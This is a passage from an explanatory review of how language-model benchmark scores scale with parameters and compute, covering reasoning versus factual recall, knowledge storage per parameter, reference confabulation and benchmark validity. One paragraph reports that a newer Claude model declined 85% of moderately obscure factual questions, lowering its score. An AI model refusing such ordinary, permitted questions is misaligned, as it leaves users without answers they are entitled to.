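Saturation probably also explains some other results. In data from commercial models, Zhang and colleagues found a clear rise with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on MATH Level 5, where Epoch AI had found a noisy trend. On an older leaderboard, the boundary rose clearly only on MMLU. It eventually became almost flat on GSM8K, but it was also nearly flat on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so the flatness was not specific to mathematics. The researchers attribute this to the age of these benchmarks or to leaked test questions.

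### A small model that is strong in mathematics

VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, had unusually extensive post-training for mathematics. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, started from a small Qwen model built for programming. They trained it on several solutions to each problem, written by stronger models, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The reinforcement learning gave the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time. Finally, they trained it on its own best solutions and on following instructions.

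The table compares it with other reasoning models on AIME 2026, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 4 billion | 57.7% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 79.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 76.2% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 70.2% |
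| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3% | 87.6% |

VibeThinker-3B matches DeepSeek V3.2 in competition mathematics with less than a two-hundredth of the parameters, but scores 12 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small network can hold the skills needed to solve problems with checkable answers, while storing broad knowledge takes many parameters.

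The results fit that idea, but GPQA Diamond is a poor test of it because the questions require long deductions as well as knowledge. Among the five models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, scores span 53 points on AIME and 35 on GPQA Diamond, or 53% and 46% of the available range after accounting for guessing. Training methods therefore made almost as much difference on the science questions as in mathematics.

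Extra computation at answer time about halved the error rate on AIME, from 5.7% to 2.9%, but reduced it on GPQA Diamond only from 29.8% to 27.1%. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out five important claims from each, and checks them. The weight of a solution is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8⁵ = 0.33. The final answer is the one with the largest total weight across the solutions.

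### Larger models of the same family

Comparisons within model families indicate that size matters for reasoning, although VibeThinker-3B might suggest that it hardly does. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) tested two pairs of reasoning models on mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming, running each model ten times. Qwen3-32B averaged 65.8% and Qwen3-8B averaged 59.4%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 66.9% and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 59.5%.

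If Alibaba trained both Qwen3 models on the same amount of text, the larger one used four times the compute, or 0.6 orders of magnitude more. Its 6.4-point lead would then work out to about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. The GPT-OSS models are mixtures of experts, so their total parameter counts don't give a similar estimate of relative compute.

Lin and Huang then looked for differences in how the models reasoned. They selected questions that the larger model answered correctly at least 60 percentage points more often than the smaller one, which left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. Another language model compared a correct solution from the larger model with an incorrect one from the smaller model and listed the larger model's advantages. Lin and Huang grouped these descriptions by meaning.

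The most common pattern was that the larger models worked out the conditions an answer had to meet and used them to rule out possibilities, while the smaller models more often relied on trial and error. In programming, the larger models also kept better track of how variables changed from step to step.

The scores are stronger evidence than the descriptions. The model that compared the solutions was told which one was correct and asked to explain why it succeeded, so it would probably have described advantages even when the result was due to luck. The selection also left out questions on which the smaller model did better.

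The chat models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* show that scale can matter within each family even when a pooled fit is poor. The four OLMo 2 models score 21%, 33%, 39% and 50% on MATH, from smallest to largest, and a straight line fitted to these scores against log compute has an R² of 0.99. A close fit is easy to get with only four points, but the slope of 18 points per tenfold increase in compute is close to Epoch AI's pooled figure of 17 on MATH Level 5.

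The five Qwen 2.5 models also improve with compute, by 21 points per tenfold increase, although most of the gain comes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They score much higher than OLMo 2 models for the same compute: Qwen 2.5 14B scores 71% with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while OLMo 2 32B scores 50% with 1.3 × 10²⁴. A single line through both families has to miss at least one of these two models by about 10 points, even though compute predicts scores within the OLMo 2 family almost perfectly.

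## Why factual recall follows model scale

VibeThinker-3B matched a model more than 200 times its size in competition mathematics but fell well behind it in graduate-level science. One possible reason is that facts take up space in a model's parameters. A model can solve many arithmetic problems with one general method, but no method gives the year a particular town was founded, so the model has to store it. If so, larger models should recall more, rare facts should need more repetition or more parameters, and post-training should add few new facts.

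### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models store by training them on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They drew the values at random, so they could calculate how much information a model needed to know them. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, and a university drawn from 300 carries 8.2. The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds no information. The total is about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

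Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and network shapes, so one person's details took up about 23 parameters. With only 100 exposures, models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain.

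Real training text is less favourable because much of it contains little worth remembering. In experiments that mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to half. Models of the same size could therefore differ considerably in factual recall, depending on their training text.

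*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found that capacity grows in proportion to model size, including for real facts from Wikidata. Capacity levelled off after about 1,000 passes through the facts. The models tested had at most half a billion parameters, so applying the result to larger models is an extrapolation.

A language model's capacity to store facts grows in proportion to its size, but its benchmark scores don't. A few facts appear very often in training text, while most appear rarely. Larger models retain rarer facts, so if a test covers facts ranging from well known to obscure, scores rise by roughly the same number of points each time model size grows tenfold.

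### Recall of scholarly references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program compared 8,913 references with online catalogues, and each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. Smith co-founded the company that makes the program, but the other four researchers oversaw its validation. The program's ratings matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

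The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. A linear fit on the logarithm of parameter count explained 79% of the variation in their average scores. For individual pairs of model and topic, size explained only 42% of the variation, and the number of publications on the topic explained a further 18%. The 79% figure is higher partly because averaging over 24 topics removes much of the scatter.

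The curve fitted to the individual pairs is:

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)))

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of publications on the topic. The formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million publications) | Rural school dropout (32 publications) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
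| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger raises its score by as much as switching to a topic with about 1,600 times as many publications. This ratio doesn't measure the effect of size relative to repetition, because a larger field produces more papers to remember as well as more mentions of each one, and the researchers couldn't count mentions in the models' training text.

A paper's citation count roughly indicates how often the paper appears in the training text. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations. For Llama 3.1 405B the median was 806, so the larger model recalled more of the less-cited papers.

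Factual recall also depends on the developer. Llama models scored above the trend line for all 16 models, while Gemma and Qwen models scored below it. Scores for models of the same size differed by up to 0.23, about 70% of the gain on climate change from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

### From famous facts to obscure ones

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested recall with 1,311 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The last column shows how steeply scores rise at each level.

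| Level | Example question | Points per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Norway? | 7 |
| 2 | Who composed the Enigma Variations? | 14 |
| 3 | In what year was the Battle of Hastings? | 28 |
| 4 | What is the computer scientist Peter Druschel's field? | 30 |
| 5 | In what year was Eliot, Maine, founded? | 22 |
| 6 | What is the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt's field? | 8 |
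| 7 | In what country is Tadekho Hill? | 2 |

Small models answer most level 1 questions correctly, and even the largest miss most of level 7. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the average score over all seven levels rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count. A straight line fitted to the scores against the logarithm of parameter count has an R² of 0.91, and about 90% of models should score within 8 points of it.

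Several choices help produce such a high R². The models span four orders of magnitude in size, and Li left out those that refused unusually often or whose recall had deteriorated in post-training. Li also tried candidate questions on six reference models of increasing capability and discarded about 15% of the questions because a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one didn't. Some of those questions were probably ambiguous, but the filter also selects for questions on which larger models do better.

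The result is also sensitive to scoring. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) re-examined the first version of the study, which reported an R² of 0.917. That version deducted points for wrong answers but, contrary to its text, kept the score on each level from falling below zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more often. Without that floor, R² was 0.815. The re-examination also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. The 0.91 comes from the study's revised version, which no longer deducts points and leaves out 89 flawed questions.

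The finding that recall at equal size has improved little over time held up better. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall at equal size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). If models had learned to store facts more efficiently at the rate an earlier study reported for general capability, the rise would have been about 1.3 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC also found no meaningful improvement over time in the first version, including when they allowed for differences between developers and removed the scoring floor.

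On the questions about names and dates, models gave the right name for the most prominent institutions and places 73% of the time, but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, but few of them mention when it opened. How well a model knows a fact therefore depends on how often the training text states that fact, and the subject's fame is only a rough guide to this.

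### What post-training changes

Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, so it is unlikely to repeat many new facts hundreds of times. Comparisons between related models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* are consistent with this. The "Pro" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offers for harder problems, scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary versions. GPT-5.4 Pro was an exception, scoring 5.5 points higher.

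Extended thinking raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without it, though the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It helped most on moderately obscure questions and not at all on level 7, which suggests that it helps a model find facts it has already stored. These comparisons use finished models, so they can't isolate exactly what post-training added.

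Post-training can also make a model appear to know less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On level 5, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. A refusal scores zero, so much of the drop may come from refusals rather than lost knowledge. Rising refusal rates could also make the comparison over time understate improvement.

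### Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks compared

The storage account predicts that recall rises with size, and the common explanation also claims that size matters more for recall than for reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 16 models and 24 benchmarks, eight classed as mainly knowledge and 16 as mainly reasoning. Within model families, average knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than average reasoning scores did. The researchers do not present this as proof that size was the cause, since larger models can also differ in their training.

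Their individual scores give a less clear picture. The table shows three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

| Benchmark | Group | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | Knowledge | 43% | 56% | 61% |
| QASC (school science) | Knowledge | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| HaluEval, question-answering part (spotting false answers) | Knowledge | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 81% | 89% | 93% |
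| AMC (competition mathematics) | Reasoning | 37% | 53% | 60% |
| MathQA, standard prompt | Reasoning | 26% | 32% | 47% |
| MathQA, asked to reason step by step | Reasoning | 74% | 79% | 85% |

Within this family, mathematics scores rise as steadily as scores on the medical and science questions. HaluEval scores don't improve on the question-answering part, but on the other two parts they rise from 67% to 81% and from 57% to 71% between the smallest and largest models. HaluEval tests whether models can recognise false content rather than recall facts, yet its three parts supply three of the ten scores in the knowledge average.

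Across the 16 models, step-by-step prompting raised reasoning scores significantly but had no clear effect on knowledge scores. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 39% on MathQA with the standard prompt and 83% when asked to reason step by step. Differences this large can make reasoning scores look erratic across models of different sizes. Recall may therefore follow size more consistently partly because it depends less on the prompt.

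### A contrary result from Llama 2

An earlier experiment found almost no relationship between size and recall. In *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave three Llama 2 models 3,070 factual questions from the LAMA collection, each with nine or ten options. They also tested whether the models could tell the correct solution to a GSM8K problem from ones with calculation errors.

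| Llama 2 model | Factual questions | Solutions with calculation errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 57.9% | 28.7% |
| 13 billion parameters | 57.9% | 30.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | 58.7% | 48.3% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that making a model larger without changing its training text adds little factual knowledge but makes it better at mathematical problems, which is the reverse of the common explanation.

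The two smaller models' equal scores are not very surprising, because at 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters would add only about 4 points. But the 70-billion-parameter model should have scored about 16 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter model, or about 7 points higher if every fact were as well known as those on level 1 of Li's test. It scored 0.8 points higher, which is within the sampling error.

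The test's format may explain why all three models plateaued at 58%. The models chose from a list, and the score depended on which option had the highest probability, so competing options could hide differences in knowledge. If the models had scored alike because they knew the same famous facts, their scores should have been much closer to 100%. The plateau suggests that the wording, the options or the scoring limited all of them.

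On a different world-knowledge benchmark, however, the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 48.9% and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.6%, according to figures that Allen-Zhu and Li cite. This 14.7-point gain is close to what Li's slope would predict. The LAMA result therefore suggests that some factual tests are insensitive to size more than it suggests that recall itself is.

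### Parameters are not the same as compute

The three 2026 studies relate recall to the number of parameters, but this doesn't establish that recall follows training compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, but the larger model has ten times the capacity.

The larger model's advantage in stored facts would probably be smaller, because it trains on each fact less often. Suppose a fact appears 1,000 times in the smaller model's 10 trillion training tokens and 100 times in the larger model's 1 trillion. At the rates Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the smaller model could store 14 billion bits and the larger one 70 billion, a fivefold difference. Even rarer facts might not appear often enough in the larger model's data for it to use its extra capacity.

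The gain in recall from a tenfold increase in compute therefore depends on how the developer uses it. The table applies Li's slope of 15.9 points and includes only the effect of model size.

| Use of ten times as much compute | Increase in parameters | Expected gain from size |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same amount of text | 10 times | 16 points |
| Larger model, with text increased in proportion | 3.2 times | 8 points |
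| Same model, more text | None | 0 points |

More training text can improve recall if the model hasn't seen the facts often enough. But developers now train models of a given size on far more tokens than they did in 2023, and recall at equal size has stayed flat. If recall depended only on total compute, it should have clearly risen. This suggests that more text has limited benefit for models that have already trained on a lot of it. The evidence is indirect, because developers also changed the content of the training text and newer models refuse more questions.

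In most pools of models, the ones with the most parameters were also trained with the most compute, so recall appears to follow both. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B and was trained with about five times as much compute on a similar amount of text. Comparing these two models can't show which increase improved recall.

Experiments that hold compute fixed better separate the effects of model size and amount of training text. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) reports training models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at several compute budgets to find the best size for each skill. Questions about knowledge favoured larger models trained on less text, especially at low budgets, while code favoured smaller models trained on more. The best size also shifted when the researchers changed the share of relevant text in the training data, so it isn't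 a fixed property of either skill. The study measured how well models predicted the answers, which doesn't translate directly into benchmark scores.

The Apple experiment doesn't show the same contrast between recall and mathematics. Under its fitted law, shrinking the model from 5 billion parameters to 1.8 billion at the same compute had the same effect on scores as dividing compute by about 1.7 on TriviaQA, which tests recall, and 2.1 on GSM8K, which tests mathematics. Recall depended on model size, but no more than mathematics did. TriviaQA was also among the benchmarks with the largest prediction errors.

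#### Models that use only some of their parameters

Mixture-of-experts models widen the gap between capacity and compute, because they can store facts in all their parameters but only the active ones count towards compute. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a 32-expert model with the same total number of parameters, although the 32-expert model used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. The 32-expert model therefore stored almost nine times as much per active parameter as the dense model.

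In Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall among 41 mixture-of-experts models, and active parameters explained 41%. This gap overstates total parameters' advantage because, as Sturb and LawrenceC point out, most of the models have between about 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a range that narrow lowers R². When the first version of the study used recall to estimate model size, its estimates of total parameters were only somewhat more accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.49, compared with 1.69 for active parameters.

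Smith and colleagues also found that total parameter count predicted recall well across 28 dense and mixture-of-experts models (R² = 0.71), though mixture-of-experts models scored lower than dense ones of the same total size.

Models that use only some of their parameters for each token add scatter to a plot of recall against compute. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token. A dense model with 21 billion parameters would need about the same compute to train on the same text, but by Li's line its recall would be 17 points lower.

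### How far MMLU measures recall

Many comparisons use MMLU to represent knowledge, partly because so many models have scores on it. Li checked how closely developers' published scores followed the logarithm of model size, and how much they rose each month among models of equal size. The fourth column gives the R² for Li's own test on the same models.

| Benchmark | Models | R² against log parameters | R² of Li's test | Rise per month at equal size |
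|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 points |

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and its scores behave much like those on Li's test, although ten models are too few for a reliable R². MMLU lies between SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond. Among models of equal size, MMLU scores rose by about 7 points a year, which would be surprising if the benchmark measured only how many facts a model can store.

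Li attributes such rises to better reasoning and language skills, but part of the improvement on MMLU probably came from familiarity with the multiple-choice format. Practice with multiple-choice questions removed the 7-point lead that newer models had over older ones trained with the same compute. MMLU's questions also come largely from exams and other study material, which cover facts that many textbooks and websites repeat. A small model may learn more of these facts from additional text, even if it has no room for obscure ones.

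MMLU is a reasonable test of well-documented academic knowledge, though it also tests calculation in some subjects and skill at answering multiple-choice questions. It is a poor test of how many rare facts a model can store, which should depend most on model size. TriviaQA and SimpleQA test recall more directly.

MMLU-Pro tests more than recall. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* classes it as mainly a reasoning benchmark, along with GPQA Diamond and ARC, but notes that MMLU-Pro and GPQA also require substantial knowledge. The stable upper boundary of MMLU-Pro scores at each level of compute therefore only weakly supports the idea that stored knowledge limits those scores.
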